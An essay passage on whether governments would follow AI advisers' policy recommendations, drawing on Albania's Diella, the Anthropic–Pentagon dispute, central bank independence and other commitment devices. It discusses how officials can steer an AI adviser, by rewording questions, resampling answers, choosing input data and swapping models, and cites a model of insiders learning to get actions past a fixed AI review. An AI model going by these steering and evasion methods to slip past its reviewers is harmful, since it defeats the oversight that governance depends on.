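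The Ming dynasty's Jiajing Emperor, who inherited the throne from a cousin in 1521, wanted imperial honours for his dead father. His senior Grand Secretary, Yang Tinghe, insisted that he treat his late uncle, a former emperor, as his father instead, and sent the emperor's orders back. The emperor fought him for three years. Yang left office in 1524, and when other officials protested that summer, the emperor had more than a hundred of them flogged, and some died. The secretaries still drafted replies for him, as they had for earlier emperors, but he resisted their advice on this question because he cared about the answer.

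Niu would reply that rulers choose "only from the menu the chancellor has printed", so the minister may never see a proposal to end the fuel discount. The system might instead narrow the definition of a qualifying lorry each year so that 5 percent of the remaining firms lost the discount. After ten years only about 60 percent would still have it. But some 50 of the 1,000 firms would lose it in the first year, and all of them would complain. A loss would be easier to hide if it were small and spread across many households, or if it were the minister's own discretion over which region gets its grant first. She might not notice that she had lost that power until she wanted to use it. So leaders could plausibly lose much of their autonomy through drift while their supporters kept almost all of their subsidies.

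A better reply is that she would notice the loss but could do little about it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will take over. After ten years of signing the system's drafts, a finance ministry might have nobody left who could write a budget, and a minister who rejected the system's plan would have no other plan to offer. But the Ming comparison is misleading here, because an AI system can replace its own draft in a minute. She would only have to ask for the same budget with the discount left in, and if the system refused, the hauliers' association would send her a draft of its own. A ministry that can no longer write its own policy depends on whoever writes it, who may well be a lobbyist.

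### Restraint that helps the neighbours

Rivalry rewards governments for following advice that makes them stronger, but much climate advice makes their rivals stronger too. Among the 20 identical countries in the earlier example, one that followed its AI adviser and cut emissions alone would lose 80, while each of the 19 that ignored the same advice would gain 20. Competition would then weaken the country that obeyed, which is the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

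Party competition has the same problem. An AI system that advised the minister's party on how to win the next election might well recommend keeping the fuel discount, because the haulage firms fund the campaign. A rival party that ended the discount on a climate model's advice would have less money and possibly fewer votes. Competition would therefore make both parties follow AI advice on winning elections rather than AI advice on climate policy.

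Some climate advice does make a country stronger. Solar power and electric lorries reduce what it spends on imported oil, and a government may follow that advice for security alone. Governments can also change the incentives, as the European Union now does by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. This removes part of the advantage of producing them in countries without a carbon price. Jedlička adds that Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and along different paths, so rivalry need not push them all towards the same policy.

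Social sustainability could suffer more than the climate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states built schools and widened political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A government that followed good advice on health or education became stronger against its rivals. If AI comes to do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and staff the security forces, governments will gain less from following such advice. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government in that position to those of oil states, which can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Such a government would still have strong reasons to follow an AI system's advice on weapons and growth, but much less reason to follow its advice on housing.

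## The view that leaders would follow only the advice that suits them

Some people expect leaders to follow an AI system's advice selectively, for example by accepting it on weapons and growth but ignoring it on housing. On this view, leaders would welcome the system because a recommendation from a clever and apparently neutral machine makes a decision look less political. They would control what officials ask it and what happens to the answers, and they would blame its advice when a decision turned out badly.

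The hypothetical minister could do all this with the three-part plan she already has. She could merge the two grant forms and announce the government's first AI-designed reform, while keeping the recommendations on the fuel discount and the tax body private. If the new form then shut some poor households out of the grant, she could blame the AI that designed it. The public would see her follow the AI's advice without knowing that she had ignored two of its three recommendations.

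Experimenters have looked for selective adherence, the habit of following only the advice that suits you, in individual officials. A government can take this habit further than any official, because it also controls which advice other people see.

### Why better advice might be no more welcome

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that people shouldn't leave every hard problem for a future superintelligence to solve. One reason they give is that leaders might not listen to it. Leaders might be unfamiliar with the system or not trust it. They might also expect to dislike its advice "even if it's correct", and follow only what they find "intuitively appealing".

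MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility that leaders would follow only the advice that suits them, but put no probability on it. As evidence, they point out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts but tend to pick people they know, who are loyal and share their ideology. This habit could easily carry over to AI, because buyers can choose a system's character too. Some systems might confirm whatever their users already believe or help a politician pursue narrow self-interest, while others might challenge those beliefs or refuse to help.

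One recommendation is to build leaders' trust in AI early. That should help a minister who is merely unfamiliar with the technology, but a minister who trusted the advice completely would still lose her donors if she ended a fuel discount that benefits them.

Elsewhere in the paper they assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models, so competition will favour honesty. This seems to conflict with their account of how officials choose advisers, but both could be true of the same minister. She would want an honest forecast of how many votes the fuel discount is worth, for her own use, and an agreeable report to publish. She could buy a separate system for each. Honest models in every minister's office would then do little for voters, who would read only the reports from the agreeable ones.

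### Albania's minister for artificial intelligence

Albania is the fullest public case of a government adopting AI for its authority. The country hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly raised corruption in public contracts in its annual reports on the country, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In January 2025 the government launched Diella, a chatbot that helps citizens use its online services portal. AKSHI, the state agency for digital infrastructure, built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

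On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama, who had just won a fourth term, presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. It would take all decisions on public tenders, Dawn (2025) reported, and Rama promised that this would make them "100-percent corruption-free". He argued that Diella was neutral because it needed no pay, had no personal interests and, in his words, "she has no cousins" (Arab News, *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, 2025). If Rama meant what he said, he was offering to give up one of a governing party's most useful privileges, control over contracts, which it can use to reward friends.

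A week later the government showed parliament a recorded video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, saying she had no ambitions of her own. Opposition members banged their desks and shouted, and the speaker halted the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella had a title but no building, staff or budget. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so he would control any decisions it made.

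By February 2026 the promise had narrowed. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* quoted Rama as saying that his government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, which did this better than people, and was not delegating final decisions.

About two months after Diella joined the cabinet, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) asked for Rama's deputy prime minister to be suspended, accusing her of breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders. The Constitutional Court barred her from her duties in February. Rama criticised the ruling and opposed lifting her immunity.

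Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that investigators took action against eight people on 16 December 2025, including AKSHI's director and deputy director. The two agency heads went under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. According to IntelliNews, as of August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two but not indicted them, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. No evidence has emerged that anyone misused the platform. But if the charges are true, the people who would have chosen Diella's data and settings had the interests that Rama said a machine would lack.

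The government still had no working system a year after the announcement. The head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in September 2026 that the project was "still in development", with the technical specifications barely drafted, ABC Color reports. The economy minister hoped to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a news release from the government's Media and Information Agency.

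In November 2026 Rama presented a new model for public purchasing, in which AI would support every step but people would still make the decisions. He said work on the new electronic system was ready to start, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would hold a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, and oversee the specifications and the evaluation of bids. He also announced a second system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports him saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

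### What Diella has decided so far

Diella had apparently not decided any public tenders fourteen months after Rama put it in charge of them. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes procurement as future work. It reports that Diella's video message for the November launch of the centralized procurement model listed more than three million interactions with citizens and over 160,000 documents issued as achievements. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that he saw no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

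Rama got headlines around the world, and Diella won an award at a government summit in Dubai, before he had given up control of any contracts. This fits the claim that leaders adopt AI for its authority. It can't test the claim that they follow only the advice that suits them, because Diella has not yet given the government any advice to follow or reject.

The retreat also has respectable explanations. Critics had asked for human oversight, and letting an untested chatbot award road contracts would have been reckless. By Rama's own figures, contracts negotiated without an open competition fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year, so his governments have accepted some limits on their discretion without any AI. But an open competition can still be rigged, as prosecutors allege happened at AKSHI.

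This view can be properly tested once the system is running. If officials overruled Diella's ranking of bids in 5 percent of all tenders, but in 40 percent of those where a firm close to the governing party would have lost, that would be strong evidence that they follow its advice selectively. Outsiders could calculate these rates only if the government published Diella's rankings along with the final awards.

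### Who takes the blame

When Rama announced the appointment, Albania's opposition asked whom the police would arrest, perhaps the programmer, if Diella made a mistake or helped commit fraud. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees in the Constitutional Court, which rejected the challenge in October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), the court found that Diella is a platform and holds no office. It reasoned that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a legal power, so the official who holds the power answers for anything done through the tool. Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have decided the merits, since a minister has to be a person who can bear political and legal responsibility.

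The ruling makes it hard for an Albanian official to blame Diella in court. But a minister who is fully responsible in law can still persuade voters that the computer was at fault, particularly if the ministry blames the software company and the company blames the ministry's data.

But a leader can't plausibly blame the system's advice for a decision unless she usually follows that advice. If voters knew that the hypothetical minister had rejected its advice on the fuel discount, they could ask why she hadn't also rejected the botched grant form. A leader who picks and chooses therefore needs to hide the advice she rejects, and the surest way is to make sure the system never gives it.

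### How to steer an adviser

The easiest method is to reword the question. If the minister asks how to meet the climate target "without raising costs for road transport", the AI system will leave the fuel discount alone, though it may answer that question very well. She could also keep asking the same question. Suppose the system recommends keeping the discount in one answer out of five. If her staff ask ten times, the chance that at least one answer supports her is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A committee of scientists would notice the repeated requests, but a chatbot with no memory of earlier ones would not. If the chatbot softened its advice as the conversation went on, she would need even fewer attempts.

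Leaders can also influence the advice less visibly, through the data they give the system. Ending the discount would save 200 million euros a year. Suppose the system weighs this against the cost of lost haulage jobs, at 50,000 euros each in benefits, retraining and lost tax. If it uses the finance ministry's estimate of 500 lost jobs, the cost is 25 million euros and it recommends ending the discount. If it uses the hauliers' association's estimate of 5,000, the cost is 250 million and it recommends keeping the discount. The reasoning would be sound in both cases, so a reviewer who checked only the reasoning would approve either report.

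A government can also choose an AI supplier whose advice suits it. Before signing a contract, it could test four companies' models on its fifty hardest policy questions, buy the one with the least inconvenient answers, and tell parliament that it had chosen on price. It can then leave out unwelcome advice by publishing a ten-page summary of a hundred-page report. Governments openly do something similar when they approve the summaries of United Nations climate reports line by line.

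A minister who cannot get the advice they want from an AI system can replace it. This would attract less attention than sacking a chief scientist, because changing to a new version of a model looks like routine maintenance. Unless somebody has kept the old version and its records, no one can show that the new one gives more convenient answers.

Fixing the system in advance gives leaders another way to exploit it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) mathematically models what happens to AI rules after a change of government. One government sets up safeguards and then an AI-assisted procedure, which needs stable criteria and good records so that courts and auditors can review it. A successor inherits the procedure and may want to abuse it. Some of the successor's possible actions are clearly lawful, some are clearly unlawful and many are contestable. The procedure passes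 or flags each one.

Clear criteria and records deter blatant breaches by making them easier to catch, but criteria that stay the same also let insiders learn which contestable actions get through. Peterson finds that once the procedure has deterred the blatant breaches, further reforms that make it both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the danger. In a traditional ministry, a leader with bad intentions has to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, whereas an AI reviewer does neither.

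The model has no data behind it, and it concerns the approval of administrative decisions rather than policy advice. It applies best to advice that takes the form of a test. If a rule required an AI system to check every budget measure for its effect on the climate, a new minister who wanted to bring back the fuel discount could have her staff rework it as a "rural freight payment" until it passed. Peterson advises judging a safeguard partly by how much it would teach a later government about getting round it, but does not conclude that governments should avoid standard rules. This puts designers in a difficult position, because ministers can easily steer a system they are free to alter, but they can study one that nobody can alter and learn how to get round it.

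### An adviser that a company can alter

An AI adviser's maker can steer it, as a government can. That possibility was central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

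The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

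The dispute was about what the military could do with a model, so it doesn't show how a government reacts to advice it dislikes. But the argument that won on appeal would apply equally to a finance ministry. A company could change how its model weighs jobs against emissions, and the ministry would then get a different recommendation on the fuel discount without knowing why. A government has good reason to distrust such an adviser, even if its advice has been sound so far.

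The obvious remedy is for the ministry to run its own copy of the model on its own computers and accept no changes it hasn't tested. But the minister would then have the control the company lost, and could alter the model's instructions with no outside firm able to object or set conditions. A state that legitimately wants to protect itself from its supplier and a leader who wants a more agreeable adviser would make the same purchase. To tell them apart, one would have to see whether the government let anyone else, such as its auditors or the opposition, question the same copy.

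### When published advice is hard to ignore

All this steering depends on secrecy, and critics of this view can reply that advice often becomes public. Once it does, a leader who ignores it has to explain why. Two British cases involving human experts point in different directions.

In 2015 the health department held back a review of ways to cut sugar consumption, which Public Health England, a government agency, had prepared. The review came out that October, after members of parliament pressed for it, and its recommendations included a tax or levy on sugary products. The prime minister's office rejected the idea the same day, but in March 2016 the government announced a levy on sugary drinks, over the soft drinks industry's objections. Publication was not the only cause. The chef Jamie Oliver had campaigned for a tax, and the finance minister expected the levy to raise 520 million pounds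 in its first year. But publication let campaigners quote the government's own experts when they challenged its position.

Publishing its advice gave Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs much less influence. In 2008 the council advised ministers to leave cannabis in the lowest of the three classes of controlled drugs. They moved it up a class anyway, as many newspapers wanted. When the council's chair, David Nutt, kept criticising the decision in public, the home secretary dismissed him in October 2009, and several members resigned in protest. The government faced some weeks of criticism but kept its policy.

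In both cases, the effect of the advice depended on how far an organised group used it. The soft drinks companies faced a popular campaign, while no group with comparable support fought for the drugs council's position. Campaigners could also quote an AI system's published report, and it might carry more weight if the government had spent a year praising the system's neutrality. But an AI system would not resign in protest, as Nutt's colleagues did.

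### When a tool adopted for show becomes a constraint

A government can also lose control of something it adopted for appearances. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 mainly to win acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, and did not expect to have to honor the human rights clauses. As Daniel Thomas recounts in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), dissidents in Moscow, Prague and Warsaw then formed groups to monitor whether their governments were complying. The authorities jailed many of them, but could no longer dismiss human rights as a purely internal matter, because their opponents could hold them to a text that Moscow could not rewrite on its own.

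Albania's 2016 justice reforms are a closer example than Diella. Parliament voted unanimously for them while Rama was prime minister, after pressure from the European Union and the United States. The reforms created SPAK, the prosecutors' office that has since charged the heads of AKSHI and pursued Rama's deputy. It is impossible to know whether any of the politicians who voted for SPAK expected it to be harmless. It could act against them because it has its own staff and legal powers and, unlike an AI, no settings that a prime minister could adjust to change its conclusions.

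Diella has no such independence, but the controversy over it has already produced a few small constraints. The lawsuit over the decrees led the Constitutional Court to declare that officials are responsible for what they do through AI, and that using AI requires a clear legal basis and human oversight. The promise about checking tenders by hand is the most likely to bind Rama, because losing bidders have money at stake and would notice at once if the files stayed closed.

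## The view that governments would bind themselves in advance

Moscow and Tirana did not plan their constraints, but other governments have bound themselves on purpose, and some people think this is how governments would come to follow painful advice from an AI system. They accept that the hypothetical minister would probably keep the fuel discount this year, because she needs the haulage firms' money. But parliament might agree today that from 2035 an independent body will end any subsidy that fails a climate test. Nobody can yet say which subsidies those will be, or whose donors will benefit from them. If the body, perhaps using an AI system, picks the fuel discount in 2036, the discount will end without the minister of the day having to do anything.

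James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) why people who quarrel over decisions can still agree on a rule for making them. People choosing a lasting rule can't predict which side of later disputes they will be on, so they have reason to choose one that works well on average. In the earlier example of 100 voters, uncertainty defeated a reform that would have helped most of them because 40 of the winners already knew who they were. If nobody had known, each voter would have had a 60 percent chance of gaining 20 euros and a 40 percent chance of losing 20, an expected gain of 4 euros, and all 100 could have voted for the reform.

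### A promise that nobody believes

Uncertainty might lead a government to tolerate a rule, but a government might also want one. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government can do worse by its own standards because it is free to change its mind, even if it knows exactly what its policies will do. Suppose it wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it will never pay for levees there. People know it will protect any houses they build, so they build, and it ends up paying for the levees.

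Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the normal rate is 5 percent, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. The government promises zero inflation. It counts 8 units of harm for each point of unemployment, and the harm it counts from inflation is the square of the rate, so 2 percent inflation does 4 units of harm.

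| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Unemployment | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 40 |
| 0% | 2% | 4% | 36 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 44 |
| 2% | 0% | 6% | 48 |

If people believe the promise, the government can reduce the harm from 40 to 36 by breaking it. Workers and firms can work this out too, so they expect 2 percent inflation and build it into wages and prices. Keeping the promise would now cause 48 units of harm, so the government delivers 2 percent and causes 44. Unemployment is no lower than before, but inflation is higher. If the government could not break its promise, the harm would have been 40.

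The problem arises even when nobody is short-sighted or selfish. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should not have discretion, but that the reason is "not that they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem occurs even in a society of identical households with no interest groups. A better adviser would not solve it either. An AI system that worked out the best inflation rate afresh each year would recommend 2 percent every time, and a government that followed this advice would keep getting 44.

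The carbon tax has the same problem. Suppose an electric lorry costs 60,000 euros more than a diesel one and lasts eight years. With the tax at 40 euros a tonne, it saves its owner 7,000 euros a year, or 56,000 over its life. With the tax at the 60 euros that the AI system recommends, it saves 9,000 a year, or 72,000 over its life. Firms will buy electric lorries only if they believe the tax will stay at 60. If they expect the minister to give way, they will buy diesel, and will then have reason to complain about the tax for eight years or until she does. This is the argument for the independent tax body in the AI system's plan. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives similar examples from bank regulation and taxation.

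### Governments that tied their own hands

Governments have applied this reasoning most fully to interest rates, which finance ministers are tempted to cut before elections. New Zealand gave its central bank independence in 1989. Gordon Brown handed control of British rates to the Bank of England in May 1997, four days after he became finance minister, though he kept the right to set its inflation target. The countries that adopted the euro in 1999 gave up setting their own rates.

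Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, against 7.6 percent in New Zealand and 8.5 percent in Spain, which had the least. As Kydland and Prescott would have predicted, the countries with independent banks did not have higher unemployment. But Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that where bankers and investors had the power to oppose inflation, they brought about both the independence and the low inflation. If he is right, the laws granting independence did less to lower inflation than the bankers and investors who supported them.

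Members of the US Congress had a harder problem with military bases, because each wanted the closures to fall in someone else's district. In 1977 they passed a law requiring lengthy assessments before any large closure, and closures nearly stopped, as Tilghman (2025) recounts in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*. In 1988 they created an independent commission to review the Pentagon's proposals and settle on one list. If the president accepted the list, Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list and could not remove individual bases. If Congress did nothing, the closures went ahead.

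If a list of base closures affected 40 of the 435 House districts, those 40 members would have to persuade 178 colleagues to reject the whole list in order to save any one base. They would also need a majority in the Senate, and then two thirds of both houses to override a veto by the president, who would already have approved the list. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's list.

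Congress authorised five rounds of military base closures between 1988 and 2005. On average, each round cut the military's infrastructure by about 5 percent, measured by replacement cost. By 2020 the Pentagon had spent $64.5 billion on the closures, about 50 percent more than the commissions had estimated, and government auditors doubted its claim to be saving $12 billion a year. Congress also never bound itself for more than a short time. The last authority it granted for closures expired in 2006, and it rejected the Pentagon's yearly requests for another round from 2012 to 2017.

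The closest precedent for a government obeying a machine is the formula that divides seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. Congress passed a new apportionment law after every census from 1790 to 1910, but failed to pass one after the 1920 census. The Census Bureau attributes this to rural politicians, who dominated Congress and stood to lose influence as the cities grew. In 1929 Congress made reapportionment automatic from the next census onwards unless it chose to intervene, and in 1941 it adopted the present formula.

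The formula gives every state one seat and then awards the other 385 one at a time. At each step it divides each state's population by the square root of n × (n + 1), where n is the number of seats the state already has, and the state with the highest result gets the next seat. A state with 3 million people and one seat scores 3 ÷ √2, or about 2.12 million. A state with 5 million people and two seats scores 5 ÷ √6, or about 2.04 million, so the smaller state gets its next seat first.

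Members of Congress knew whom the formula would hurt at first. Compared with the previous method, it moved one seat from Michigan to Democratic Arkansas, and the House passed it by 210 votes to 142, according to Voteview's *77th Congress > House > Vote 11*. But they could not know what it would do in later decades. Montana lost one of its two seats after the 1990 census and challenged the formula in the Supreme Court, where it lost. New York lost a seat after the 2020 census because it was 89 residents short. Congress did not change the formula either time. Karlan (2018), in *Reapportionment, Nonapportionment*, calls the process since 1941 the model of a "machine that would go of itself". When President Donald Trump wanted a different result in 2020, he left the formula in place and ordered officials to exclude immigrants without legal status from the population figures, but his term ended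 before they had done so.

Governments have also bound themselves to one another. In the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, they agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. They also agreed on a way to tighten the cuts as the science improved. Members consider expert assessments and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every member without ratification by any parliament. An adjustment adopted in Quito in November 2018 took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

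The richer members used this procedure to bring forward their deadlines to a 75 percent cut by 1994 and a complete phase-out by 1996. The world has since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the planet to recover by about 2040. But members have agreed on their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a country would behave if it were outvoted.

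### Five conditions

These four cases are some of the most successful examples of governments binding themselves in advance. Governments have had more mixed results elsewhere, for example with pre-agreed catch formulas for fish, national carbon budgets and formulas that cap deficits. The four successes have most of their features in common.

| Condition | Interest rates | Base closures | House seats | Ozone adjustments |
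|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losers are unknown in advance, or few | Unknown, since rates go up and down | Few: the districts on the list | Unknown beyond the next census | Few: a handful of chemical makers |
| The choice is all-or-nothing | One rate for the whole country | The whole list or none of it | One formula for all states | Members bargain first, but the result binds all |
| People can check the result | Monthly inflation figures | The closures, but not the savings | Simple arithmetic | Reported production and trade |
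| The default takes effect without a vote | The bank's rate applies | The list applies after 45 days | Seats follow the census | Cuts apply after six months |
| Leaving has a high price | Investors demand higher interest | A majority in both houses, and probably two thirds | A new law that most states must like | Members restrict trade with outsiders |

Climate policy does not meet the condition on losers well, because the 1,000 haulage firms and the coal towns already know they would lose. Delay helps a little, because firms have less to protect in 2036 than they have today. An AI adviser would reduce that advantage, because the better it predicted who would lose, the sooner they could organise. If an AI told all 100 voters how they would fare, the reform would get 60 votes, which is enough to pass an ordinary law. But many constitutional changes need a two-thirds majority, so the 40 losers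 could block one.

An all-or-nothing vote by parliament on a single list of subsidies to end or power stations to close is easier to arrange, and an AI system might be very good at drafting a list that left most districts better off. But a base-closure commission dispersed once it finished its list, so members of Congress could not go back to it for a version that spared their own bases. An AI adviser would still be available after drafting the list. Ministers who wanted to keep a fuel discount could ask it for more versions that did so, and then argue over which was best.

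Kydland and Prescott wanted rules so simple that it would be "obvious when a policymaker deviates". Carbon dioxide from burning fuel roughly passes this test, because statisticians can estimate it from fuel sales. Social sustainability fails it, because a government might improve health while housing got worse, and people disagree about how to weigh one against the other. An AI system could combine everything into one score, but people would have to trust its weights. Anyone with a calculator can check the result of the seat formula and whether Congress followed it. If the AI system recommended a carbon tax of 60 euros and the minister set 55, anyone could see that she had departed from the advice, but hardly anyone could confirm that 60 was correct. A minister who wanted to escape the rule would use that doubt to justify departing from it.

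Parliament could easily write a default into climate law, such as a carbon tax that rises every January unless members vote to stop it. It would be harder to let an AI system's figure take effect by default. Albania's Constitutional Court has ruled that a technological tool cannot hold a legal power, and Australia's Constitution may set a similar limit. Where such a limit applies, an official would have to sign each figure and could refuse. A body of human experts, unlike an AI system, could hold the power itself.

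The biggest difference between commitments on interest rates and on climate is probably how much a government loses by abandoning them. From 1993, British governments had a policy of raising fuel duty every year by more than inflation, partly to cut emissions. Gordon Brown ended it in a speech in November 1999, after protests by lorry drivers. He had also given up control of interest rates, but he never took that back. Doing so would have alarmed investors and raised the government's borrowing costs, while giving in to the lorry drivers mostly cost him tax revenue. Countries also lose little by leaving the Paris climate agreement, which imposes no trade penalty for doing so. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The European Union's carbon charge on imports may in time penalise weak climate policy, much as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions penalised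 countries that didn't join.

An AI adviser would make it even easier for a government to abandon its commitment. The government might struggle to give up AI altogether, but it could keep the AI and quietly ask for different advice.

### The pressure on the Federal Reserve

A parliament can repeal the limits it sets on itself, so critics say such limits last only while people in power want them to. The US Federal Reserve has been a test of this since 2025. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove one only "for cause". Trump has called for interest rates of 1 percent or lower, according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026). The Fed's range is now 3.75 to 4 percent, and inflation is about 3.7 percent.

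In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a sitting governor before, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Lower courts kept her in office while she sued. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, revealed that the Justice Department had sent the Fed subpoenas in a criminal investigation of his testimony about building renovations. A federal judge threw them out in March, finding that their "dominant (if not sole) purpose" was to pressure Powell to give in or resign, as CBS News' *Judge quashes subpoenas sent to Federal Reserve* reports. Thom Tillis, a senator from Trump's party, had blocked Trump's choice for chair, Kevin Warsh, until the investigation ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge quashes subpoenas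 in Justice Department's investigation of Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026).

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court's six conservative justices held that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). In a separate case that day, about Fed governor Cook, the Court made an exception for the Fed by five votes to four. It held that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing her, and that courts can review his reasons. It did not decide whether he has good cause to remove Cook. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority saw the Fed as following the first two national banks, which it said reflected the founders' belief that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.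 Chief Justice John Roberts noted that "ruinous financial panics" had followed when the country last gave up such a bank, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026).

Trump has not given up on removing Cook. In October he set up a committee of three officials from his administration, including his economic adviser, to consider whether there is cause to do so. The committee is due to hold a closed hearing on 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook has declined to appear and says the committee has already made up its mind, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Warsh took over as chair in May, but the Fed still raised rates in September. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair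 Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that it will probably raise them again at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

The protection has therefore held so far against a president who plainly wanted to loosen it, which is more than the critics would have predicted. But the Supreme Court upheld it by a single vote, and Congress could remove it by passing an ordinary law. The two rulings are also discouraging for anyone who wants to create a new body of this kind. A president could probably dismiss the members of an American climate board at will, with or without an AI system to advise it, because the board could not trace its history to an eighteenth-century bank.

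A commitment can be worth making even if it is eventually broken. Cook has kept voting on interest rates for more than 15 months since Trump tried to fire her. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules should take effect only after two years, so that governments could not change them for short-term reasons. That delay would be too short for the carbon tax. A haulier who buys an electric lorry needs the tax to last eight years, and a company that builds a power line may need it to last forty, which is longer than the Bank of England has controlled interest rates.

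## The view that elected governments should not defer

Some political philosophers think elected governments should keep the right to refuse advice, and that refusing can be right even when the advice is sound. They object that a carbon tax body that lasted forty years would overrule ministers chosen by voters who are not yet born. Supporters of binding rules see this as an advantage, because it stops those ministers from giving way to groups such as lorry drivers. If the philosophers are right, a government that often rejects its AI adviser's recommendations may be doing its job.

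Suppose the minister's country spends 400 million euros a year on a subsidy that keeps the mines open in a coal region. The mines employ 8,000 miners, and the power stations that burn their coal emit 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The AI system recommends ending the subsidy, closing the mines, paying the miners their full wages for two more years, and then spending the subsidy money on heating support for poor households across the country. Its forecasts are accurate, and the plan serves the government's adopted climate and social goals. Would she be wrong to say no?

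### Knowing better and being in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund thinks that the quality of a plan cannot settle who should rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he rejects the step from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "I should rule", replying, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he points out that patients are sensible to defer to doctors, but that a doctor's right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to command them needs some other basis, and expertise alone can't provide one.

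In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund grants for the sake of argument that a small group knows better than everyone else what the government should do. But he holds that a right to rule needs a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. He excludes crazy or vicious views, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. On his view, even if the pope knew God's will, Catholics could not rightly force their doctrine on atheists, because an atheist's doubts are reasonable even if they are wrong.

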